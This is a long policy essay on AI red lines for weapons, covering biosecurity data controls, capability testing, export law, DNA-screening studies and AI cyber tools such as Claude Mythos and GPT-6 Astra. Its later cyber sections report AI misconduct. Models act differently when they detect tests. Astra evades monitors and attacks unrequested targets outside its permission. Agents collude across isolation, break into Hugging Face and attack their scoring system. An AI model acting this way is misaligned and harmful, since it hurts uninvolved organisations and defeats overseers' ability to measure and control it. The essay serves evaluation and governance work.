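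Virologists have good reasons to want a specialised model. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces one called LucaVirus, explains that viruses evolve so quickly that a newly discovered one may not resemble anything in the databases. Standard methods, which rely on finding a similar known sequence, then reveal little about what the new virus does. LucaVirus's developers say that technical and biosafety challenges have held back the use of AI in virology. With a specialised model, a vaccine laboratory would not need Evo 2 to cover human viruses. But such a model also concentrates the most sensitive knowledge in one place, which strengthens the case for controlling access to it.

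*Protein Set Transformer* considers this problem and judges that its model poses little risk, because only four of the human viruses in the training data are on an American list of bioterrorism agents and the model analyses whole proteins, not individual letters of DNA. These are sensible reasons, but the share of dangerous viruses in the data is only indirect evidence. A model might learn something about human viruses from their relatives in other animals, so testing its capabilities would be more convincing than counting the dangerous viruses in its training data.

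Excluding data is most useful for a model that anyone can download, and people have downloaded Evo 2's code more than 88,000 times. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as a test case for whether excluding data still works as a safeguard once other people can modify the model. A regulator should look at that evidence before accepting data exclusion as proof of compliance.

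Evo 2 is also useful for protection. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) applies it to mixtures of DNA from many organisms, such as those in an environmental sample, to look for signs that matter for biosecurity. The researchers have kept their code and data private and will share them with suitable people after a review, which is a small-scale form of vetted access. This preserves most of the scientific value, though other scientists can't freely check the results and the researchers themselves decide who is suitable.

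### Viruses that a model designed

In 2025, researchers used genome models to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The team adapted the genome model Evo 2 to a well-studied bacteriophage with 11 genes and tested 285 of the resulting designs in the laboratory. Arc Institute reports that 16 of them, or about 6%, multiplied and slowed the growth of the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. It calls these the first AI-designed organisms shown to work in experiments.

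That is a gain for medicine, although treating patients is still some way off. It is also good evidence for the narrowness reply, because the team used a model that was never trained on human viruses. An even more limited model might have been enough. Arc Institute says Evo 2 outperformed its predecessor mostly because of a better design, not because of the additional species in its training data. The earlier Evo, trained on bacteria and similar simple organisms, has also produced useful results. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers used it to design working genes by prompting it with neighbouring stretches of DNA.

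Some of those genes form toxin-antitoxin pairs, which many bacteria carry naturally. A crude filter might block the work because of the word "toxin". Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a scientist would only need a peaceful reason for making them.

A weapons red line wouldn't forbid designing a bacteriophage unless it covered the design of any working virus. But the experiment makes it harder to choose a safe threshold. Arc Institute expects it to lead to larger and more complex designs, and some of the skill may carry over from one kind of virus to another. *From prompts to genomes* adds that designs can differ greatly from anything in nature and still work. Reviewers learn less by comparing such designs with known organisms, so the paper says it is more important to test what they do and whether they are safe.

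### Where researchers would put the controls

*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for overseeing AI models before they become widely available, while their developers can still change or withhold them. It also warns that companies and governments hold biological data that outsiders can't inspect, so a model's abilities may be hard to judge from public information. Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, whose work the OPCW report discusses, propose testing biological models to identify those that could significantly help with the most serious kinds of misuse, then adding technical safeguards where necessary.

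Others would put the main control at the point where a design becomes a physical object. In March 2024, a group of protein designers published a statement saying that the benefits of current AI for their field far outweigh the potential for harm. They promised to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The main attraction of this approach is that it leaves research on a computer almost unrestricted. However, it depends on every supplier screening orders effectively, and novel designs are harder to screen.

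Few people who want restrictions object to vaccine research, and the makers of virus models accept that some biological knowledge is dangerous. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for a gene-editing method, and the geneticist George Church both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. Doudna's and Church's signatures show that prominent life scientists can support red lines in principle, though signing the call doesn't commit anyone to the FAQ's wording on weapons.

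They disagree about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. If developers leave out viral data whenever they are unsure, virologists will lose useful predictions for a benefit that nobody can measure. But a mistake could be permanent if developers include the data and publish the model. Vetted access avoids the worst of both outcomes, provided that virologists can get it quickly.

### Rules on dangerous pathogen research

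Governments already decide who may do dangerous biological work. In the United States, laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register under the Federal Select Agent Program, and the government screens the people who handle them. These rules apply no matter who funds the research.

In May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* suspended US federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that could have significant consequences for society by making a disease more harmful or easier to spread. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace a 2024 policy on such work. The office missed the September deadline, and it is unclear whether a replacement has since taken effect. The 2024 policy had encouraged, but not required, institutions to oversee some computer models that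 could help design dangerous agents.

The executive order is stricter than the weapons treaties because it covers research that seeks or achieves certain dangerous results even when the purpose is peaceful, such as making a virus more transmissible to prepare a vaccine. Supporters of AI red lines could cite this as a precedent for limiting legitimate research when an accident or theft would be catastrophic. But the order withholds funding from particular experiments, whereas a ban on a model's capability would affect everyone who uses the model, including people whose work carries no such danger.

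Other countries also regulate places, people and projects. British law requires laboratories to tell the Home Office about the listed pathogens and toxins they hold, and the police can order better security. Canada requires a licence for work with most human pathogens, and security clearance for people who handle the most sensitive ones. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires laboratories to register riskier work or get approval for it. These systems control the materials microbiologists can use and some of the experiments they can do, without limiting how skilled they can become.

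An AI company could give fuller access to laboratories that a government has already registered. That would spare each virologist a separate application and let the company rely on checks it can't carry out itself. But many legitimate researchers work only on computers and hold no pathogens, so they have no registration to show. Scientists in countries without such a system would have the same problem, including some in places where new diseases are most likely to emerge.

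Registration also offers little protection against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the person who mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001 was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any credential check. A company that gives vetted scientists fuller answers would therefore still need to record their questions and have someone qualified to notice when a scientist on a vaccine project asks for information that vaccine work doesn't require.

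## Testing AI models for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons danger

A regulator can't enforce a weapons red line without knowing what a model can do, and the most direct way to find out is to ask the model for help with a weapon. A good test therefore produces some of the knowledge that the red line is meant to keep from spreading, so testers have to keep their results secure.

### How a test works and what it puts at risk

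Testers first choose a threat, such as a science graduate trying to make a known toxin. They then work out which steps would be hardest for that person, because help with an easy step adds little danger. A detailed list of the hard steps would also help an attacker, so testers can publish the general type of threat and keep the list within a small team.

Researchers next write questions and tasks. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) lists short questions about weapons knowledge, long conversations about planning an attack, and projects that a model must carry out in many steps. The answer key is itself a hazard because it collects correct answers in one place. Researchers therefore often use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "benign proxy tasks", such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. These are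 much safer, but a model could be better or worse at the real task than at the proxy.

For the most demanding tests, developers use a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse. Otherwise testers can't easily distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has it but refuses to share it. The difference matters because users can often get around refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. A stolen helpful-only model would answer dangerous requests that commercial models are trained to refuse, so a developer has to keep it on closely guarded machines, let few people use it and record every session.

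Experts then probe the model, rephrasing questions and giving it tools to test the limits of what it can do. They may learn something new about weapons, or get an answer that nobody has written down. Background checks reduce that danger, as does a rule to stop once an answer is good enough to score.

The worst behaviour experts find is only a lower limit on what a model could do, however long they spend testing it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A team that makes 200 attempts has an 82% chance of never getting it, while thousands of users might get it several times a day. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, a testing group, found so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it didn't consider its results reliable evidence of the model's intentions. The same behaviour in a weapons test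 could hide an ability from the model's overseers. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current tests can't rule out a given dangerous ability.

Grading is difficult because nobody can check a weapon design by building it. Graders have to rely on judgement, and they can disagree as widely as the chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 did. Their notes are also sensitive, since a corrected answer is more dangerous than the original. Graders can reduce this risk by recording only a score.

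The last step is to decide who sees the results. An attacker can learn what to ask a model from a report on exactly where it helps most. Anthropic publishes only the average number of critical mistakes in its virology planning trial, which is a reasonable compromise because outsiders can compare models without learning what the mistakes were. But readers have to trust the graders. Outside testers make that easier, and Bloomfield and colleagues name the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Deloitte among those that developers use. Casper and Mindermann want secure systems in which outsiders can test a model but can't copy it, and the developer can't see exactly which tests they run.

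### Nuclear tests need a government

Private testers can do much of this work for biology because textbooks and journals contain so much of the knowledge. They can't do the same for nuclear weapons in the United States, because the Atomic Energy Act classifies information about weapon design by default, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. A company therefore can't just hire a physicist to write an answer key.

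Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

After a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials worded it so that the company's staff could lawfully read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. They checked the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, because the agency couldn't share its secrets and the company wouldn't share its users' conversations.

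In testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic gives the overall accuracy as 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In real use almost none are, so mistakes on harmless conversations matter much more than they did in the test. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of them. Once in use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

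Anthropic's account includes the classifier's scores but not the findings of the government's red-teamers. The public therefore knows that the filter works fairly well, but not how much the underlying model could have helped someone build a bomb. This is probably unavoidable, because full publication might have revealed classified information, but other countries would have to take an American verdict on trust. A country without nuclear weapons would find the verdict especially hard to check, because it has no weapon designers who could recognise a correct answer.

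### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Some tests produce a clear public benefit despite their dangers. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which use software to compare each order with known toxins and viruses. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began investigating whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software would not recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

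In the first trial, nearly all the altered versions of the poison ricin passed the screening, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). The team later generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers then worked with the makers of the screening software to fix the weakness.

Before the repair, one screening tool caught only about 23% of the altered sequences, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Afterwards, the average tool caught 72%. The more widely quoted figure of 97% comes from Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. It is the repaired tools' average for only those designs that a computer analysis judged more likely to work like the original protein. The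 improvement was large, but the 23% and 97% figures are not directly comparable, because the first describes one tool and the second is an average over a more dangerous subset.

The team worked only on computers and never made the toxins, which limited the danger but left it unable to say whether the altered proteins would be poisonous. A later laboratory study using harmless proteins suggests that current design tools struggle to disguise a protein that well without destroying its function. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four repaired tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

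Confidentiality was harder to manage. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council saw an early paper on the work and advised the team not to distribute it. The researchers decided they could safely tell people who already had the skills to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since secrecy wouldn't stop them. They published in October 2025, two years after the first trial, when most suppliers had repaired their software. Researchers can apply for tiered access to the sensitive data through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. These precautions delay scientists who want to check the results, but they gave suppliers time to fix the flaw before the public heard about it.

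A ban on AI tools that can redesign toxins would have made this study illegal. It would also have removed the threat if everyone had obeyed. But the same kind of tool can design medicines, and anyone could already download the ones Microsoft used.

### Legal obstacles for testers

Testers can break the law by accident even where no red line exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that running or publishing a study of how AI could help with weapons might violate national security laws or weapons treaties.

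American export rules are a particular problem because they treat giving controlled information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. The government may take a month or more to grant permission, while companies try to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its model, risk a penalty, or leave out foreign experts, which weakens the test because few people have the right expertise.

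The Commerce Department controls dual-use technology and lets companies share some biological information with nationals of 43 friendly countries without a licence. The State Department controls military information and requires permission to share it with almost any foreigner. Both departments exempt published information, but not confidential test results. Another rule forbids Americans to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest testing shouldn't count as assistance, but they want the government to confirm this so that researchers don't have to fear prison.

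*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that some laboratories have stayed within the law by testing only information that the rules don't control. This leaves the most dangerous subjects untested. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences.

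Bloomfield and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet set conditions. Approved organisations could work with foreign experts from low-risk countries if they screened their staff, kept records for the government and accepted regular audits. The researchers don't want to abolish the export rules. Those rules also give companies a reason to test their models, because a developer might be liable if its public model gave controlled information to a foreign user.

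University researchers and other independent testers also need protection from the companies whose models they test. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour for outside evaluation in an open letter, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some protection through company policies and guidance from the US Justice Department. Protection from legal action by a company wouldn't help a tester who broke export law, so outside teams may need protection from both.

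### What the red lines would do to testing

The weapons example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* applies only to deployment, so it doesn't restrict testing before release. Drafters should still state that giving an outside tester access isn't deployment. Otherwise, a company could refuse outside testing and claim that the law prohibits it.

A ban on development or capability would affect testing much more. If the law treats a model as unable to help with weapons when it reliably refuses, the finished product might be legal but the helpful-only version illegal. A company would then have to break the law to show that its product complies. Developers would find it difficult to avoid creating a helpful-only version because they usually wait until late in training to teach models to refuse, and until then a capable model has few safeguards. If the law instead counts hidden knowledge as a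 capability, the finished product is illegal too, and a company that suspects its model has such knowledge has a strong reason not to test for it.

The IDAIS weapons rule can be read as allowing a test model kept under restricted access, but a cautious company lawyer might advise against relying on that reading. The argument that the red lines are narrow enough to spare legitimate work therefore fails for a ban on models capable of helping with weapons, unless drafters exempt testing.

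### Designing an exemption

The Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work, which would seem to include a safety test, but its limit on quantities doesn't help in assessing an AI model's answers. An exemption for "protective testing" would need more specific conditions.

| What to specify | A workable condition | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Developers, government institutes and outside teams that a regulator has approved, with background checks on staff | Small groups may wait a long time for approval |
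| Where | Isolated machines that record all use, with no way to copy the model out | Testers have less freedom to use their own tools |
| On what material | Harmless substitutes wherever they give a useful answer, and classified material only on government premises | Substitutes leave more doubt about the real danger |
| Who sees the results | The regulator and the people fixing the model see everything, while the public sees scores and the release decision | Independent scientists can't check all the evidence |

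The exemption should also cover fixing the weaknesses that testing finds. Microsoft's study would have been much less useful if its researchers had not been allowed to share altered sequences with the companies that had to fix the weakness they found.

The most serious objection is that a government could run a weapons programme and call it testing, because a weapons programme and a testing programme might both use an unrestricted model, employ weapons experts and keep their results secret. The danger is greater when the tester also makes weapons, as the NNSA's parent department does. That arrangement is unlikely to hide much, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons. Other governments would have more reason to suspect a military laboratory that privately tested models on biological weapons.

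A state willing to break the Biological Weapons Convention in secret wouldn't wait for a testing exemption. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told reporters that too much attention to flaws in screening software could distract from the larger threat such states pose. But the exemption could give one of them an excuse if someone discovered its model.

Inspectors could make it harder to pass off weapons work as testing by checking what happens after a model succeeds. A tester only needs to know that the model can solve a problem, whereas a weapons programme needs the solution. The exemption could require testers to write their questions and stopping rules in advance, lock away or destroy complete answers after grading, and send none of them to a laboratory that could make the weapon. A government would have trouble justifying continued work on a design long after it had enough evidence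 to score the model.

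## Offensive security work and the line against AI cyberweapons

The red lines on cyberattack come closer to an ordinary commercial service than the lines on biological and chemical weapons do. A virologist can protect people from a virus without infecting anyone, but a security firm often has to break into a client's network to find out whether an intruder could. Companies pay for these break-ins, which increasingly use AI.

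### Why defenders attack

A penetration test is an attack that the target has ordered. The client and the testers first agree in writing which computers the testers may attack, when, by what means, and whom to call if something breaks. The testers then map the network, look for weak points, use one of them to get in and see how far they can go. An automated scanner might list 500 flaws without revealing that an apparently minor one lets an attacker reach the payroll system. The testers' report shows the client which flaws to fix first.

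The client's consent makes offensive security testing lawful. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act both punish unauthorised access to computers, and a tester who goes beyond the agreed machines loses that protection. The consent must also come from someone entitled to give it. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired two testers to break into a courthouse, and the county sheriff arrested them because he thought the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An AI agent could run into the same problem much faster, because a company's network usually connects to its suppliers' machines.

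Searching for flaws in a program usually needs no consent, since a researcher can run a copy on her own computer. If she finds a flaw, she may write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it, to confirm it is real. She then tells the program's makers privately. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to wait 90 days before publishing, so that the makers can release a repair, called a patch, and users can install it. A flaw that the makers don't yet know about is a zero-day, and an attacker who finds one first can use it until someone notices.

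### What each text would forbid

The IDAIS rule on cyberattack covers any system able to cause serious losses by itself. An unsupervised penetration-testing agent must be able to break into well-defended networks, and it could cause such losses if someone aimed it at a bank without permission. The rule would therefore forbid the agent even if it had never harmed a client.

The developer might argue that the agent cannot attack anyone else because separate software blocks every machine outside the agreed list. That is a fair argument if the developer hosts the service, but someone who steals the model could run it without the block. The developer could also have a person approve each step of an attack, so that the agent no longer acts autonomously. Many clients would accept this, because human testers already supervise their tools, but it would be expensive for a company that wants to test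 thousands of machines every night.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* restricts only the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, so a company may build such an agent and supply it to vetted customers. Two other texts forbid breaking into computer systems, but only one mentions authorisation.

| Text | An AI agent that runs authorised penetration tests | A powerful hacking model that only vetted defenders can use |
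|---|---|---|
| Russell | Forbidden if "cyberinfiltration" includes break-ins that the owner has ordered | Allowed until it breaks into something |
| World Economic Forum | Allowed, because the client authorises access | Allowed if it stays within its authorisation |
| IDAIS | Forbidden if it could cause serious losses without human help | Forbidden on the same condition |
| Global Call | Allowed with controls on who gets it | Allowed |

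### What AI has found for defenders

Defenders were already using AI to find and fix software flaws in 2025. That August, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US military research agency DARPA, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The same month, Google said its bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, had discovered 20 flaws in open-source software. By October, another Google agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months.

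In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe the reasoning as "defenders-first", since the aim is for defenders to find and fix flaws before the ability spreads. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

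Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the more serious ones. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model was good at finding flaws but often overrated their severity.

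A less capable model would partly substitute for the most capable ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests defenders would lose a lot if they had to use the weaker model. But companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A ban on only the most capable models would leave defenders with useful tools, though attackers who ignored the ban might have better ones.

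The same skill is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in sequence. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. Completing a whole range is much closer to the attack that IDAIS describes than finding a single flaw is, though at a real company, unlike on a range, staff might notice the intruder halfway through.

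The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers at first by reducing the time and expertise they need, although investment may later shift the advantage to defenders. According to Tsinghua University, the mid-2026 IDAIS London Declaration's signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some of the attack capabilities of states within a year.

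### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The Global Call's minimum list of cyber dangers includes finding and exploiting zero-days at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Project Glasswing, which exists to protect software, already finds flaws faster than people patch them. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

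The backlog has grown since then. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm's researcher Patrick Garrity counts 37,966 findings by early November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. That is about 0.6%, but this rate is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. A fairer rate can be calculated from Garrity's figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws on Anthropic's public list that it had reported to them. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some projects repair flaws without announcing it.

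Garrity also complains that Anthropic has shifted the work of checking reports onto the people it promised to help. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Defenders want exploits because of false reports like these. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real before a volunteer spends time investigating it.

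Another of Garrity's criticisms is weaker. He could attribute 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. He takes this as evidence that the results don't match the launch publicity. It could equally mean that Anthropic found the flaws before any attacker did, which was the purpose of the project.

Companies that repair their own code do somewhat better. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), Glasswing partners and Anthropic had together found more than 135,000 flaws by October, and more than 9,300 patches had followed, or about seven per 100 flaws. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the real total of flaws is at least five times higher.

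Whether the Global Call's example would forbid Glasswing depends on the words "exploitation" and "uncontrolled". The example refers to discovery "and exploitation", and Mythos Preview does write exploits. For example, it built one for a flaw in the security library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker host a convincing fake of a bank's website. If "exploitation" includes writing exploits to confirm a flaw, Glasswing meets that part of the description, and only the word "uncontrolled" keeps it from being forbidden. Drafters could define exploitation as using a flaw against a system without its owner's consent.

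They should also reconsider the comparison with patching. Patching speed depends on how much time volunteer maintainers have, so a model could cross the line without changing, just because maintainers were busy. Slow patching is a good reason to limit who gets the model, but a developer can't use patching speed to determine in advance whether her product is legal.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

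OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model's cyber ability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. As with self-improvement, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Global Call's FAQ quotes this rule to show that companies have started putting red lines into practice.

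OpenAI had to apply the rule sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In a test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it also found and exploited two previously unknown ones. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest cyber functions reserved for a small group of testers.

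OpenAI did not loosen the threshold to let Astra through. The definition in the September announcement is almost word for word the one from 2025, and the company applied it to its flagship product. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached the threshold. A company that can rewrite its rule at that point is in a very different position from one bound by a treaty.

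Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. Between the August warning and the September announcement, the company held back some training but did not halt, continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could reply that the rule applied only from 1 September, when it concluded that Astra was Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. That reading fits the wording, but it also means a company never has to halt if it finishes the safeguards before it finishes the assessment.

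The 2025 framework left OpenAI to write the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI set the standard, judged that Astra met it and earned the revenue from the release. The rule had some effect, because it led to a delay and new safeguards. But OpenAI could satisfy it without anyone else's agreement, so it was much weaker than a ban "under any circumstances". This rule, the campaign's own example of a working red line, permitted the forbidden capability within a month of the first warning.

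The safeguards are strong but imperfect. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. This exaggerates the danger, because real attempts aren't independent and separate filters check what the model lets through, but it shows why OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone.

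A second safeguard monitors for unauthorised actions that the model takes on its own. It works partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this method has become less reliable. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Independent results are also less reassuring than OpenAI's. In OpenAI's own test, which tempted models to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra did worse than Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its permission, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute used a pre-release version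 and had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. Astra's rate may be higher partly because a better hacker completes more of the attacks it begins. Even so, a regulator shouldn't accept OpenAI's result as proof that Astra stays within its permission.

The IDAIS rule would have required OpenAI to withhold Astra from everyone, including people who wanted it for accounting software or mathematics. That would be a large loss, since much of a model's hacking ability comes from the programming skill that customers pay for. A release prohibition allowed OpenAI to sell the model while blocking its most dangerous use. OpenAI expects the blocking to interrupt some innocent work too, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the company's programming interface stops.

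### Who gets trusted access

OpenAI plans to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions from the first testers to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic has described its equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, in more detail. Anthropic created the three-level programme in October 2026 by merging Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico.

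| Level | What members may do | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | Look for and repair flaws in their own code, with the usual safeguards on | Anyone |
| Defense | Respond to break-ins, analyse malicious software and confirm flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws, after an identity check |
| Red Team | Carry out authorised penetration tests | Organisations only, with a company check and secure logins |
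| Specialized | Test systems such as power grids and flight control, with almost no restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government |

This arrangement doesn't block most commercial penetration testing, which firms carry out for clients. But a self-employed tester can't join the Red Team level, however good she is. A student who wants to become a security researcher needs a record of discoveries to get the tools that would help her make them, though she can still use the public models on her own code. Anthropic has good reasons for both rules, because a lone applicant is easier to impersonate than a company and harder to hold responsible.

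Foreign governments have a bigger complaint about access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) noted in June that Britain had access to Mythos, that Anthropic had offered it to the EU, and that OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its own cyber model. Most other governments had neither model, although their hospitals and power stations run much of the same software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had by then announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 members at that point were about 0.1 per cent of that number.

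Membership also depends on decisions in Washington. After the June expansion, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company has since been able to offer newer models, but a foreign bank that organised its defences around Mythos would have to plan for losing it suddenly. If an international red line relied on trusted access, states outside the favoured group would be agreeing to a ban that could exempt their rivals' companies but not their own. An international body that vetted defenders would be fairer, though the company that owns the model would still have to cooperate.

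Trusted access may not protect anyone for long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If one of these companies published its model's weights, attackers would have the same capabilities, and vetting would only inconvenience defenders. The Global Call's ban on uncontrolled release would be most valuable in preventing this. It would take nothing away from Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing customers, because both companies already control who gets the strongest functions. But it would also stop developers from giving those functions to everyone, which would deprive defenders too poor or too small to pass the checks of something useful.

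### Test agents that broke into real organisations

In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could write exploits, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, a group that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

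Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced its cases to evaluations that people had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 outside systems.

The tests were legitimate, and a regulator would want companies to run them. But the break-ins didn't help the tests. OpenAI wanted to know how well its agents could solve the exploit tasks it had set, and an agent's score no longer measures that if the agent attacks the scoring system. Hugging Face hadn't consented and had to deal with an intrusion. A penetration tester who did the same to a client's supplier would probably lose the contract and might face prosecution.

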